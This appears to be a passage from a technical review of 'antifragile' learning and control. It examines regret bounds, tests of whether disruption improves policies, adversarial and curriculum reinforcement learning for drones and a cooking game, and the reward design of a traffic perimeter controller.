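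*Adaptive online learning in dynamic environments* (Zhang, Lu and Zhou, 2018) proves a lower bound on regret proportional to √(T(1 + V)). If the environment never settles down and V stays at a tenth of T, this bound is proportional to about 0.32T, so the algorithm incurs a roughly constant penalty at every step and regret grows in proportion to volatility. *A closer look at temporal variability in dynamic online learning* (Campolongo and Orabona, 2021) derives a lower bound of V raised to any power between 0 and 1. The power can be 0.9, for example, so a regret of √V is impossible in the worst case.

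Many published algorithms have regret that grows more slowly than T, but Jin points out that this usually depends on V also growing more slowly than T. If the environment keeps changing at a steady rate, the guaranteed bounds on regret grow linearly with T and no longer satisfy the definition.

Jin accepts the proofs but argues that their worst cases may be too pessimistic for real settings. The hardest cases involve changes nobody could anticipate, whereas physical systems tend to change smoothly, repeat themselves or switch between a limited number of hidden conditions. If a city's surges come only from football matches, heavy rain and holiday weekends, a controller that has learned a response to each needs only enough time to recognise which one has begun. Jin cites results in which, if the number of hidden conditions is limited, regret grows more slowly than T however often the environment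 switches. K then corresponds to the number of steps the agent needs to recognise the condition. With the three-minute steps that Sun and colleagues use, a controller that needs five steps would take 15 minutes.

Jin acknowledges that the guarantee fails when a new kind of condition appears. Assuming smooth and predictable change may also exclude black swans, the rare, unforeseen events with large consequences that the paper is named after. The definition therefore looks most attainable for shocks that recur. Jin suggests that learning to adapt quickly could cover some of the other shocks, but lists practical algorithms as future work.

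### Testing before and after

The second kind of gain, improvement over time, is measured by Flowerday and colleagues' G, which is the adapted system's performance under a shock minus the original system's performance under the same shock. To test a learning policy this way, researchers need to keep a frozen copy of the original and run both versions on the same surges, with the same random numbers in the simulator. The test surges should be new but similar to those the policy learned from, because it could pass a test on old surges by memorising them.

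The test also needs the comparison described earlier, a copy that trains for just as long without surges. These invented scores show why that copy matters, and why the test should include calm days:

| Version of the policy | Unseen surges | Calm days |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 100 |
| After training with surges | 75 | 94 |
| After equal training in calm | 68 | 101 |

G is 15, but 8 of those points came from extra practice and only 7 from the surges. The surge-trained copy is also 7 points worse than the calm-trained one on calm days, so it does better overall only if surges arrive on more than half of all days. Researchers couldn't learn any of this from G alone. Because training involves chance, they would also have to repeat the whole comparison with several training runs before treating a difference of 7 points as real.

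This test is much harder outside a simulator. Flowerday and colleagues note that an operator usually has only one physical system, which can't be in its old and new states at once. To run both versions, the operator needs a digital twin (a detailed simulation of the real plant), a reversible change, or a separate control system.

A trend over time is not enough to show a gain. In recordings from an industrial control testbed, Flowerday and colleagues found that later attacks tended to push the process less far from normal, with a rank correlation of −0.688 between the order of the attacks and the size of the deviation. They don't call this a gain, because their study has no step in which the system adapts and then faces a comparable attack again. The later attacks might have been milder.

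They also propose an Antifragility Score, a weighted sum of the Jensen gap, G, the reduction in susceptibility and the improvement in recovery time. With equal weights, a system that scores −0.4 on the Jensen gap and +0.4 on each of the other three would get +0.2 overall. It would still fail their rule that the Jensen gap and G must both be positive, so the separate values are more informative than the sum.

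### A positive gap while quality falls

*When Stress Becomes Signal* shows how little a favourable score can have to do with better performance. The researchers applied their method, CAFE, to five language-model system designs, including a single model, a debate between an optimist and a pessimist, and an ensemble of independent analysts.

The task was to assess the risks facing a bank. The researchers wrote 50 clean prompts and made ten stressed versions of each, adding contradictory claims, excess detail, ambiguous references and out-of-date figures in varying amounts. An automatic judge scored every answer on four qualities, including its coherence and how well it resolved contradictions.

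CAFE's Jensen gap doesn't measure these scores directly. For each design, the researchers fitted a model that predicts the judge's scores from the amount of stress in the prompt. They then ran it in reverse, to estimate how much stress each answer appeared to reflect. The gap is

CAFE gap = spread of the estimated stress − spread of the stress they had put in

where spread is the variance added up over the four types of stress. If the real stress on one scale were 0.1 above or below its average and the answers looked as if it were 0.2 above or below, the spread would rise from 0.01 to 0.04, a gap of +0.03. CAFE labels a system "antifragility-compatible" if its gap exceeds 0.01.

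All five designs passed, with gaps between 0.078 and 0.0975 and confidence intervals well above the threshold. All five also gave much worse answers under stress, with average quality falling by 31.8% to 35.4%. The ensemble had the largest gap and the largest fall, from 0.84 to 0.54.

The paper states that detecting useful stress does not yet produce improvement. It argues that a later system could learn from a wide spread of responses, for instance by sending contradictory prompts to the debate design. The experiment included no such learning and covered only one subject area.

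Measurement noise could also explain part of the gap. On average, the fitted models account for just under half of the variation in the judge's scores. If running the models in reverse turns some of the unexplained variation into apparent stress, the estimates would spread out even for a system with nothing to learn from. The confidence intervals don't rule this out, because resampling the same estimates keeps their noise. A before-and-after test would show whether the gap predicts any later improvement.

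### A recommended set of measures

No single number can support a claim of gain, so a study should report several:

1. **Absolute performance at every disruption size, including none.** This belongs in every report, in ordinary units such as vehicle-hours and beside the same figures for rival methods. It shows at once that B is a better controller than A and that C is a bad one. It is also the only direct check on whether a policy does better in a disruption than in calm. Jin adds that the tester has to expose the system to different levels of stress in controlled experiments, since a single run can't establish the property.
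2. **The worst cases.** The report should give the size at which each controller gridlocks, the share of runs that gridlock, and the shortfall below a failure level chosen before the test.
3. **The Jensen gap, if the claim is about variability.** The policy should be frozen, and the report should state the range and spread of disruptions. The range should end before gridlock.
4. **The before-and-after difference, if the claim is about improvement.** It needs unseen disruptions of the same kind, a copy that trained for as long in calm, and a second comparison on calm days.
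5. **Skewness and dynamic regret as supporting evidence only.** Skewness can help to describe a cost curve that the reader can also see. Regret is useful where researchers can compute a good comparison sequence, because it shows how much of a loss a better policy could have avoided.

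## Training on random, adversarial and staged disruptions

Researchers can add disruptions to training by varying the conditions at random, training a second agent to cause failures, or starting with mild disruptions and making them stronger. Each method can protect a policy by teaching it to lose less when conditions go wrong, but the policy gains from disruption only if it ends up better than the same amount of ordinary training would have made it. The clearest sign of a gain is a higher score without disruptions. Two recent drone studies don't make that comparison. A study of a cooking game does, and its disruption-trained policies did better, though the disruptions may not be the reason.

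### What each method selects for

Suppose a traffic controller can settle on one of two strategies, with these invented scores:

| Strategy | Calm | Surge |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | 20 |
| Cautious | 90 | 70 |

Ordinary training produces the fast strategy. If surges occur at random in a share p of training runs, the fast strategy averages 100 − 80p and the cautious one 90 − 20p, so they tie at p = 1/6. With surges in 10% of runs, the fast strategy still scores higher (92 against 88), so training still produces it. Training produces the cautious strategy when surges occur in half of all runs, because it then averages 80 against 60 for the fast one.

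Adversarial training looks for the policy with the best worst case instead of the best average. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) describes this as a max-min problem:

max over π, min over ν, of the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here π is the policy being trained, ν is the adversary's policy, and each reward depends on the actions of both. The adversary receives −r whenever the policy receives r. If the adversary can cause a surge in every run, the fast strategy scores 20 and the cautious one scores 70, so training leads to the cautious strategy no matter how rare real surges are.

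A curriculum trains the policy on disruptions in order of increasing difficulty. The policy's final behavior depends heavily on the last stages, so a policy that finishes training on only surges may lose its ability to handle calm conditions.

In this example, moving to the cautious strategy lowers the score on calm days by 10 points. Ordinary training already optimizes only the calm score, so disruptions can raise that score only if ordinary training has missed a better strategy. A third strategy might score 105 in calm and 75 in a surge, and the disruptions might happen to steer the search towards it. This is possible because training a neural network often produces a strategy that isn't the best one.

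### Random variation and Doyle's example

In 1978 the control theorist John Doyle published an example of an optimal controller that can fail after a tiny change in the system it controls. It stabilizes an unstable system using noisy measurements, and no other controller performs better on average. Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, calculate that in their version of the example the system becomes unstable if its response to commands strengthens by 0.07%.

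They then used reinforcement learning to search for a controller, with 30,000 random starting points and 100 improvement steps from each. The best policy had a control cost about 8% above the optimum and tolerated a strengthening of only about 1%. Such a policy might work in a simulator but fail on a real machine.

To remedy this, Venkataraman and Seiler multiplied each command during training by 1 + δ, where δ is a random number between −b and b. They tried values of b from 0 to 0.4 and repeated the search 20 times for each. As b increased, the controllers tolerated larger changes, but their performance fell. They found the same pattern in a simplified model of a flexible aircraft, and they describe b as a knob for trading performance against robustness.

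The paper doesn't say explicitly whether the cost was measured with the perturbations off. A large gain was impossible in Doyle's example anyway, because the search without perturbations had already come within about 8% of the best achievable cost.

The kind of disruption matters as well as the amount. In Doyle's example, stronger random pushes from outside produce a more fragile controller, though an engineer might expect a tougher one. This happens because the pushes don't change how the system responds to commands, and the danger comes from changes in that response.

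Random variation takes the least compute of the three methods because it needs only random numbers, not a second network. But it makes rewards noisier, so it may take more runs to tell a good policy from a bad one.

### A second agent trained to cause failure

The idea that attacks might strengthen a policy appeared early, in the title of Behzadan and Munir's 2017 paper, *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*. They tested performance in the Atari game Breakout under attacks that occurred with a given probability. Those scores measure how well a policy is protected against attacks. Showing that it gained from them would require comparing the attack-free scores of policies trained with and without attacks.

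In the same year, Lerrel Pinto and colleagues published *Robust adversarial reinforcement learning*, which trains a policy against an adversary that pushes on a simulated robot. Solving the max-min problem exactly can be prohibitively hard, so their method trains the policy and the adversary in turn, keeping one fixed while the other learns, as *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) explains.

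Pinto and colleagues report in their abstract that their policies, trained against an adversary, beat the baseline even with no adversary present. This is the right comparison for testing whether the policies gained from disruption, but the improvement can be attributed to the adversary only if the baseline had as much training.

Training an adversary alongside the policy takes extra computation. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) compares schemes that update the adversary once or three times for each policy update, for a total of two or four updates where ordinary training needs one.

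The adversary can also easily be too strong. *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that the adversary's best choice is almost always the largest permitted disturbance, even when the policy is still too weak to learn from it. It therefore rewards the adversary partly for cooperating, so that disturbances start small and grow as the policy improves. *Adversary A3C for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2019) instead adjusts the maximum disturbance until the policy gets useful practice but can still reach its usual performance. If the limit is too low, the policy learns little more than it would from ordinary training.

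A policy can also overfit to one particular opponent. *Improving Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) describes a method in which the adversary mixes its latest attacks with an average of its past ones. According to the paper, this trains policies better than Pinto's method does and avoids overfitting to the disturbances.

### A curriculum for drones under false satellite signals

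Sun and colleagues increase disruptions step by step in their traffic study, but the most detailed recent curriculum is for drones. In *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments*, Panda, Perrusquía and Guo (2025) trained a simulated drone to reach a destination among moving obstacles. An attacker can make such a drone misjudge its position by broadcasting false satellite-navigation signals, which is called spoofing.

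They began with adversarial training in which the drone's action was 90% the policy's choice and 10% the adversary's. Larger shares for the adversary, up to 40%, gave lower and more variable rewards. They then altered the drone's observations in 13 stages. At each stage, an algorithm took ten steps to find a harmful change within a limit ε, which rose from 2 to 5 in increments of 0.25.

The main risk is that the critic, the network that estimates future rewards, drifts as the observations get worse, and the policy then loses skills it had. To limit this, Panda and colleagues use the temporal-difference (TD) error, the gap between the critic's estimate and an updated estimate one step later that includes the reward received. If the critic's estimate is 10, the drone receives a reward of 1, the estimate for the next state is 12 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the error is 1 + 0.9 × 12 − 10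 = 1.8.

Each round of training aligns these errors with those of the previous stage:

1. Take 128 errors from the previous stage's critic as a fixed reference.
2. Calculate 128 errors for the current critic on flights with the stronger perturbation.
3. Sort both lists, pair the smallest with the smallest and so on, and average the absolute differences. This average is the Wasserstein-1 distance.
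4. Adjust the current critic to reduce the distance, then update the policy and its adversary.

When a stage ends, its errors become the reference for the next one. If the reference errors are 1, 2 and 4 and the current ones are 5, 1 and 3, the sorted pairs differ by 0, 1 and 1, so the distance is 2/3. (In practice the researchers use normalised squared errors.)

Sorting the errors discards which situation produced each one. A critic that is accurate near obstacles and wrong in open air could have the same sorted errors as one with the opposite weakness. A small distance therefore shows that the errors are about as large as before, but doesn't prove that the drone has kept its earlier skills.

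Panda and colleagues also derive a limit on how far performance can fall under a new attack, provided that the attack produces errors similar to those of the last stage. The proof seems to use a standard inequality backwards. The inequality shows that similar inputs to a smooth function produce similar outputs, but very different inputs can do so too, so two different attacks could produce the same errors. The case for the method therefore depends on the simulations.

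Under a constant false offset in position, the adapted policy completed 99–100% of missions within the limit of 500 steps, compared with 20–24% for the best of the rivals trained for robustness. An ordinary policy without robustness training beat several of those rivals, so training on the wrong disruption can be worse than training on none. Completing a mission here means only arriving in time, so these figures don't measure collisions.

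The second attack makes obstacles seem further away than they are. Most policies still reached their destination, but the adapted policy's median step count was up to about 22% lower than that of the best competing robust policy.

Three details of the design weaken these results:

- **Choice of policy.** The adaptation never used spoofing, but the researchers justify keeping the policy from ε = 4 by comparing it under spoofing with those from ε = 3 and ε = 5. The attack was therefore not entirely new to the procedure that produced the policy.
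- **Size of the steps.** Steps of 0.25 gave higher and steadier rewards than steps of 1 or 2. But over the same range, those larger steps allow only four stages and two. If every stage lasts equally long, the finest schedule also provided more than three times as much training as the next.
- **Number of training runs.** The researchers leave tests with independently trained policies for future work, so the results may partly reflect one lucky run.

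The adaptation took 2.35 hours on one workstation graphics card and adds no computation in flight. It is unknown whether it improved or harmed normal flight, because the paper gives no spoofing-free results for the adapted policy and no comparison with equal training on accurate observations. The limit ε never falls below 2, so the drone never practises with accurate observations during adaptation. Panda and colleagues say that their method bounds the trade-off between normal performance and robustness but does not eliminate it.

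### ASGARD and the missing attack-free test

*ASGARD* (Salehi and Pattabiraman, 2026) addresses attacks that alter a drone's commands after the policy has issued them. It places a small network, the monitor, between the policy and the motors. The monitor is trained on a mix of clean and attacked steps to output the policy's original command. During training, a "teacher" version of the system also receives information about the attack, such as its size and duration. A "student" version then learns to make the same corrections using only the drone's recent movements and commands, since a real drone wouldn't have those attack details.

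The table shows the share of simulated missions that each system completed. ARMOR is an earlier controller designed to withstand false sensor readings.

| Command under attack | Policy alone | ARMOR | ASGARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch (forward and back) | 18% | 25% | 95% |
| Roll (sideways) | 19% | 23% | 94% |
| Thrust (up and down) | 61% | 68% | 97% |
| Gain (overall speed) | 64% | 85% | 94% |
| All four | 0% | 0% | 67% |

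ASGARD had no crashes when one command was under attack and crashed in 10% of missions when all four were. It also handled unfamiliar attacks fairly well. After training only on pitch attacks, it completed 77% of missions under the other three kinds, compared with 49% for ARMOR. After training only on gain attacks, it completed 74%, compared with 31% for ARMOR, although it completed only 44% when the pitch command was under attack.

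In the training curves, ASGARD reached a reward of about 4,500 when it trained under attack and about 4,000 when it trained without attacks. This difference isn't evidence of gain, because the rewards come from two systems trained separately, in different conditions and for different lengths of time. The attack-free run lasted a million steps, while the run under attack took up to two million to level off.

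To test for a gain, Salehi and Pattabiraman would need to fly the attack-trained drone with no attacks and compare it with one that had the same amount of attack-free training. These flights would also show whether the monitor ever changes a command that was already right, which would be a drawback of the protection.

### A cooking game that allows the comparison

*Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (Wang and Liu, 2025) comes closer to a fair test. It uses Overcooked, a game in which one policy controls two cooks who make and deliver onion soup. A disruption makes up to three small changes to the kitchen before the game starts, such as leaving an onion or a dish on an empty counter. When an algorithm chose the changes to lower the score as much as possible, some scores fell almost to zero.

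A disruption can also be too strong if the policy earns no reward under it. The policy then has nothing to learn from, so further training on the same disruption may not help. Wang and Liu's method, Boosted Adversarial Training (BAT), therefore begins with a supervised stage, in which the policy learns to act in altered kitchens much as it did in the normal one. The policy then trains for another 8 million steps on a mix of normal and altered kitchens.

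The control group received the same amount of further reinforcement learning without BAT. Two other groups provide useful comparisons. One trained on the same mix of kitchens as BAT but had no supervised stage. The other used RADIAL, an existing method that protects against small changes in observations. These are the average scores in the normal kitchens:

| Kitchen | Extra ordinary training | Mixed kitchens only | BAT | RADIAL |
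|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 341.8 | 311.7 | 372.8 | 273.6 |
| Cross | 399.5 | 391.7 | 459.7 | 287.6 |
| Double Rings | 325.2 | 304.1 | 373.3 | 204.6 |
| Double Counters | 304.7 | 330.8 | 352.8 | 218.4 |
| Matrix | 320.6 | 330.9 | 335.9 | 202.2 |
| Clear Div. | 549.5 | 540.4 | 612.2 | 303.5 |

BAT beat additional ordinary training in all six kitchens, by 5% to 16%. Wang and Liu repeated the comparison with policies that had first trained alongside a variety of partners, and BAT won by 5% to 25%. If the groups are treated as independent, only six of these 12 differences are more than twice their combined standard error, but BAT did better in all 12 comparisons.

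The improvement may not come from the altered kitchens, however. Without the supervised stage, the same mix of kitchens gave lower scores than additional ordinary training in four cases out of six, although Wang and Liu don't say how long that group trained. The supervised stage also makes the policy less certain of its choices in altered kitchens, which could lead it to try more alternatives later and find better ones. To separate these explanations, Wang and Liu would have to give the control group a similar supervised stage with only normal kitchens.

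Even if the disruptions did cause the improvement, the BAT policies still scored lower when the game started in an altered kitchen. In the Cross kitchen, BAT averaged 460 with no changes, 279 with random changes and 196 with the most damaging ones. Policies given additional ordinary training scored lower in all three cases and lost far more to the changes, averaging 400, 36 and 5.

### The control experiment

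The before-and-after test described earlier compares the disrupted policy with its frozen original and with a copy trained for the same time without disruptions. When a method has several stages, the undisrupted copy also needs the same number of simulation steps and policy updates, and the same extra stages, such as BAT's supervised stage, run on undisturbed data.

Another copy should get the same amount of training, but with harmless variety, such as different starting positions that don't lower scores. If it improves as much as the disrupted copy, the benefit came from variety rather than disruption. Researchers should use the same rule to choose the final version of every copy, based on runs kept separate from the test.

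Training the policy and its calm copy on equal data is different from giving them equal computing time. If the adversary is updated three times for each policy update, the calm copy could have up to four times as many policy updates in the same computing time. Matching the data shows whether a policy learns more from disrupted experience than from calm experience. Matching the computing time shows whether the method is worth the extra computation. Researchers should report both comparisons, because a method that passes the first test could still fail the second.

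If training for disruptions lowers a policy's score in normal conditions, whether to use it depends on how often disruptions occur. In the Coordination Ring kitchen, RADIAL scored 68 points less than additional ordinary training in normal games and 50 points more after random changes. It is therefore the better choice only if changes occur in more than about 58% of games. BAT involved no such trade-off in that kitchen because it scored higher than additional ordinary training in both conditions.

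## Designing the observations and reward of a traffic controller

Disruptions in training can help an agent only if it can detect them and earns more reward for handling them well. Sun and colleagues used a standard learning algorithm but redesigned the observations and reward of Zhou and Gayah's 2021 perimeter controller. The older agent relied on traffic demand data, while the new one observes how quickly traffic is building up. The new reward includes a small penalty for filling a region too fast as the region nears its critical accumulation.

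### Two regions and four groups of cars

The simulated city consists of a centre, C, and an outer region, O, around it. The model sorts cars by location and destination, so n_OC is the number of cars that are in the outer region and heading for the centre. Two equations describe the traffic heading for the centre:

change in n_OC per second = q_OC − u_OC × M_OC

change in n_CC per second = q_CC + u_OC × M_OC − M_CC

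The second equation is the one given earlier for trips that end in the centre, with letters instead of numbers for the regions. As before, q is new demand, u is the share that the controller admits, and M is the rate at which cars would leave each group if nothing held them back. Swapping the letters gives the equations for trips that end in the outer region, which have their own control, u_CO.

Each region's MFD sets its total outflow, G, and each group of cars gets a share of it in proportion to the group's size:

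M_OC = (n_OC / n_O) × G_O(n_O)

Suppose the outer region holds 10,000 cars, 2,500 of them are heading for the centre, and the MFD gives a total outflow of 8 cars per second. A quarter of the cars are heading for the centre, so a quarter of that flow, 2 cars per second, reaches the boundary. If both controls are limited to between 0.1 and 0.9, the controller can admit between 36 and 324 cars in one three-minute step. The upper limit of 0.9 allows for the time that signals lose when they change between red and green.

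Cars that the controller holds back stay in the outer region's traffic and slow it down. But the model has no separate queue at the boundary, so it can't simulate waiting cars blocking the junctions behind them. Sun and colleagues leave that problem to more detailed traffic simulators.

### How the agent learns

The actor-critic algorithm described earlier is called deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). It suits controls that can take any value within a range. The actor has two hidden layers of 64 units and two outputs, one for each control. Training repeats these steps:

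1. The actor chooses the two shares, plus some random noise, and the simulator runs for three minutes.
2. The algorithm stores the old state, the action, the reward and the new state in a replay buffer, which holds 10,000 such records.
3. The algorithm draws a random batch of records. Mixing old and new records matters because consecutive steps are too alike to teach the networks much.
4. For each record, it calculates a target, y = r + γQ′(s′, μ′(s′)), where s′ is the new state. Q′ and μ′ are copies of the critic and the actor that the algorithm updates less often. Without these copies, every change to the critic would also move the target.
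5. It adjusts the critic towards these targets. It then calculates how the critic's estimate would change if the controller admitted slightly more or less traffic, and adjusts the actor in the direction that raises the estimate.

Developers usually reduce the noise and the learning rates (the sizes of the adjustments) to almost nothing during training. Sun and colleagues keep both fairly high so that the agent can still adapt when disruptions begin. The drawback is that the policy never fully settles.

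Anyone reproducing the controller will find conflicting initial learning rates in the paper. It lists 0.004 for the actor and 0.008 for the critic in its table of settings, but selects 0.008 for the actor and 0.004 for the critic in its sensitivity analysis.

### What the agent observes

Zhou and Gayah's agent observes the size of each of the four groups of cars and the demand for each type of trip. Current demand is very hard to measure because road detectors can't count how many people have just set out for the centre. Their controller therefore uses an estimate of the daily average, which is least accurate on unusual days.

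Sun and colleagues replace demand with three other quantities, so the state becomes

[n, Δn, Δ²n, M]

For each group of cars, n is the count, Δn is its change since the previous step, Δ²n is the change in Δn, and M is the trip completion or transfer rate. The agent therefore observes 16 numbers, while the older agent observed eight.

If three successive counts are 3,000, 3,200 and 3,500, then the latest Δn is 300 and Δ²n is 100. If Δ²n stays at 100, the next count will be 3,900. The count of 3,500 alone doesn't distinguish this region from one that is emptying.

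The completion rates also let the agent infer recent demand. Cars heading for the centre leave the model only when they finish their trips. If their number across both regions rises by 540 in three minutes while 900 trips finish, 1,440 new trips must have started, or 8 per second. The neural network receives the information needed for this calculation, though it doesn't carry it out explicitly.

Accurate demand figures can also mislead a controller, because they include arriving cars but not those already stuck. Sun and colleagues found that the older controller reopened the boundary soon after demand peaked, while the centre was still badly congested.

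The main weakness of the new observations is that differences magnify measurement errors. If errors in successive counts are independent and have a standard deviation of 50 cars, the error in Δn has a standard deviation of about 71 and the error in Δ²n about 122. The simulations include no sensor errors. In a test with more erratic demand data from Zurich, Sun and colleagues calculated the differences over a moving window of ten steps. This smooths out random fluctuations but probably also delays the warning of a real surge.

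The counts aren't easy to obtain either, since a detector can't measure where a car is going. Sun and colleagues therefore also tested the controller with only measurements that a city could realistically collect.

### Completed trips and the damping penalty

The reward at each step has three parts:

reward = completed trips + damping penalty + redundancy term

The first part of the reward counts trips that end in either region, and only this part represents the controller's objective. The other two parts are shaping terms, which are extra rewards that guide learning.

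A shaping term can help because a mistake takes time to reduce the reward for completed trips. With discounting, a trip lost to gridlock an hour from now counts only 12% as much as one lost immediately. A penalty applied when the centre fills too quickly gives the agent a much earlier signal.

The damping penalty discourages abrupt changes in the controls:

damping penalty = −(|change in u_OC|⁶ + |change in u_CO|⁶)

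Sun and colleagues added it because the controls often oscillated once the agent could observe differences. The oscillation may barely affect the number of completed trips, but traffic lights at the boundary shouldn't switch between long and short greens every few minutes.

Raising the change to the sixth power makes the penalty for small changes tiny. A change of 0.1 incurs a penalty of 0.000001, while a jump across the whole range, from 0.1 to 0.9, incurs 0.26. Splitting that jump evenly over two steps reduces the total penalty to 0.008, so the agent can still close the boundary quickly with little penalty if it takes more than one step.

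The penalty depends on the previous control setting, which the state doesn't include. The agent can only roughly infer that setting from how the counts have changed.

### The redundancy term

The redundancy term rewards the agent for keeping spare room in a region. Sun and colleagues compare this room to the buffer times in a train timetable, except that its size varies with the traffic. They calculate the term from the slope of the MFD:

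h = (change in the region's total completion rate) / (change in its number of cars)

Δh = h now − h one step earlier

redundancy term = sum over both regions of (0.01 × α × h + 0.02 × Δh) × f

Here α is 1 if the number of cars has risen or stayed the same and −1 if it has fallen. The factor f equals 1 at the critical accumulation and concentrates the effect near that point.

The slope h is positive below the critical accumulation and negative above it. The first part of the term therefore rewards the agent for moving towards the critical accumulation from either side and penalises it for moving away. The second part penalises filling and rewards emptying, by an amount that grows with the speed of the change.

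The invented district from earlier sections shows the effect. It completes the most trips, 6 per second, when it has 4,000 cars, and it jams at 8,000. The calculation divides the number of cars by 8,000 and the trips completed per second by 6, so that the two values are similar in size.

Suppose the district fills from 2,400 cars to 2,800 and then to 3,200. Its completion rate rises from 0.84 to 0.91 and then to 0.96. Each step adds 400 cars, or 0.05 of the maximum, so h falls from 0.07/0.05 = 1.4 to 0.05/0.05 = 1.0, and Δh is −0.4. At 3,200 cars f is 0.905, so the redundancy term is

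(0.01 × 1 × 1.0 + 0.02 × (−0.4)) × 0.905 = +0.0018

The table compares this with three other cases.

| Number of cars | Situation | h | Δh | Redundancy term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 → 2,800 → 3,200 | Filling, below the peak | 1.0 | −0.4 | +0.0018 |
| 4,000 → 3,600 → 3,200 | Emptying, below the peak | 0.6 | +0.4 | +0.0018 |
| 4,000 → 4,400 → 4,800 | Filling, above the peak | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.0127 |
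| 5,600 → 5,200 → 4,800 | Emptying, above the peak | −1.0 | +0.4 | +0.0163 |

The district ends at 96% of its maximum completion rate in all four cases, so the reward for completed trips is the same at that moment. The redundancy term, however, is slightly positive on the safe side of the peak, negative if the district is filling on the congested side, and most positive if the district is recovering.

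The term also turns negative before the district reaches the peak. With a curve of this shape and these weights, it does so when the district is one and a half steps' worth of cars short of its critical accumulation. The term turns negative at 3,400 cars if 400 are joining per step, and at 3,700 if 200 are joining. The agent therefore has a reason to restrict the inflow earlier when the district is filling faster.

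Keeping the number of cars below the peak lowers the trip completion rate only a little, because the curve is nearly flat at the top. With 3,400 cars, the district still completes trips at 98% of its maximum rate, and 600 more can enter before it reaches the peak.

Sun and colleagues say the second part also rewards a count that slows down as it approaches the peak. But on this curve, a slower approach only reduces the penalty. The second part becomes a reward only if the district holds fewer cars than it did two steps earlier.

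In this example the term is never more than about 2% of the reward for completed trips, but that share depends on the scaling. If the calculation used raw numbers of cars and trips, h would be around 0.001 and the term would have almost no effect. The weights therefore make sense only with their units, and they would probably need tuning again for a city with a different MFD. Sun and colleagues found that weights 100 times larger gave worse results than leaving the term out.

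The ratio h is undefined when the number of cars doesn't change, so a program needs a rule for that case. If a lane closes and completions fall while the number of cars hardly changes, h becomes a very large negative number, and the agent receives a heavy penalty for something it didn't cause. Sun and colleagues smoothed their simulated MFD because kinks in the curve made the differences jump. Measurements from real streets would be much rougher.

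### A mistake in the printed weighting function

The factor f should be 1 at the critical accumulation and fall towards 0 as the region empties or jams. The printed formula is

f = (1 + cos(π(n_crit − n) / n_crit)) / 2 if n is at least n_crit

f = (1 + cos(π(n − n_crit) / (n_cap − n_crit))) / 2 otherwise

where n_crit is the critical accumulation and n_cap is the number of cars at gridlock.

The two cases look reversed. Below the critical accumulation, the number of cars can fall by at most n_crit, so n_crit belongs in the denominator there. Above it, the number can rise by at most n_cap − n_crit. In the invented district both distances are 4,000, so the mistake makes no difference to the calculations above. But real curves are lopsided. This is what happens if the critical accumulation is 4,000 and gridlock occurs at 12,000:

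| Cars in the region | f as printed | f with the cases swapped |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| 4,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 8,000 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 12,000 | 1 | 0 |

As printed, the formula removes the redundancy term at 8,000 cars, when the region is badly congested but can still recover, and restores it at full strength when the region has gridlocked. This contradicts the function's stated purpose, so it is probably a typing error and may not be in the code that produced the results. Anyone implementing the formula should swap the cases.

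### Where the design came from

Cristian Axenie, a coauthor of the traffic study, had developed many of these ideas in earlier work on control systems. Axenie, Kurz and Saveriano (2022) introduced the approach in *Antifragile Control Systems*, where they applied it to cancer therapy using a model of how a tumour, the immune system and a drug interact. Axenie then applied it to traffic lights and to a mobile robot in two later papers.

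Traffic is full of cycles. Commuters arrive in daily waves, and each traffic light repeats a sequence of red and green. Axenie and Grossi's *Antifragile Control Systems* (2022) therefore models a city's lights as a network of oscillators that influence one another. For example, if two junctions have 60-second cycles and are 15 seconds' drive apart, starting the second green a quarter of a cycle later lets a group of cars pass through both. The paper aims to coordinate the whole region, while existing systems tend to manage only a junction, a corridor or a district.

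Axenie et al. (2021) also used oscillators to adjust green times in an earlier system, *OBELISC*. They represented traffic with spiking neural networks, whose units communicate in brief pulses as nerve cells do, and evaluated the system on real traffic data. Axenie and Grossi add antifragile control to the oscillator model. They report from experiments with a real-world setup that it can handle volatile traffic and uncertainty about which disruptions will occur. But timing individual lights is a different task from deciding how many cars may enter a district, so these studies offer little direct evidence about perimeter control.

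The robot study gives a clearer picture of the method. Axenie and Saveriano (2023), in *Antifragile Control Systems*, designed a controller that keeps a motorised wheelchair on a planned path despite faults. It doesn't learn from experience. The researchers derived its control law mathematically, using three techniques:

- **Separated time scales.** A slow outer loop chooses the wheelchair's speed and direction, while a fast inner loop drives the motors. Within the inner loop, the motors respond quickly to the current error and its rate of change, and only slowly to the error that has built up over time.
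- **Redundant overcompensation.** The controller briefly commands more speed than the path requires when the path starts to bend the other way. The researchers describe this overshoot as building up capacity for what comes next.
- **Variable structure.** The controller switches its commands to keep a chosen combination of errors at zero. One such combination is the rate of change of the lengthwise error plus λ times the error itself. While it stays at zero, the error shrinks exponentially. With λ = 2 per second, it falls to 14% of its size in one second.

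Axenie and Saveriano compared this design with three others, which they label robust, adaptive and resilient. They tested all four with faults such as slipping wheels, a flat tyre and a bump in the motor shaft. Their controller had the smallest position errors under every type of fault, but these were only slightly smaller than those of the robust controller, which kept the wheelchair's heading more accurate. The robust controller also uses a variable structure, so that technique may explain most of both controllers' performance.

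In the hardest test, faults began 10, 28 and 46 seconds into the run. The antifragile controller stayed closest to the path, and its error sometimes shrank further shortly before the next fault. The controller may just have been recovering from the previous fault, which wouldn't count as a gain.

Their definition of antifragility is also hard to reconcile with the one in the traffic study. They require the tracking error to be a convex function, but error is normally something to minimise, and under Sun and colleagues' convention a convex cost indicates fragility.

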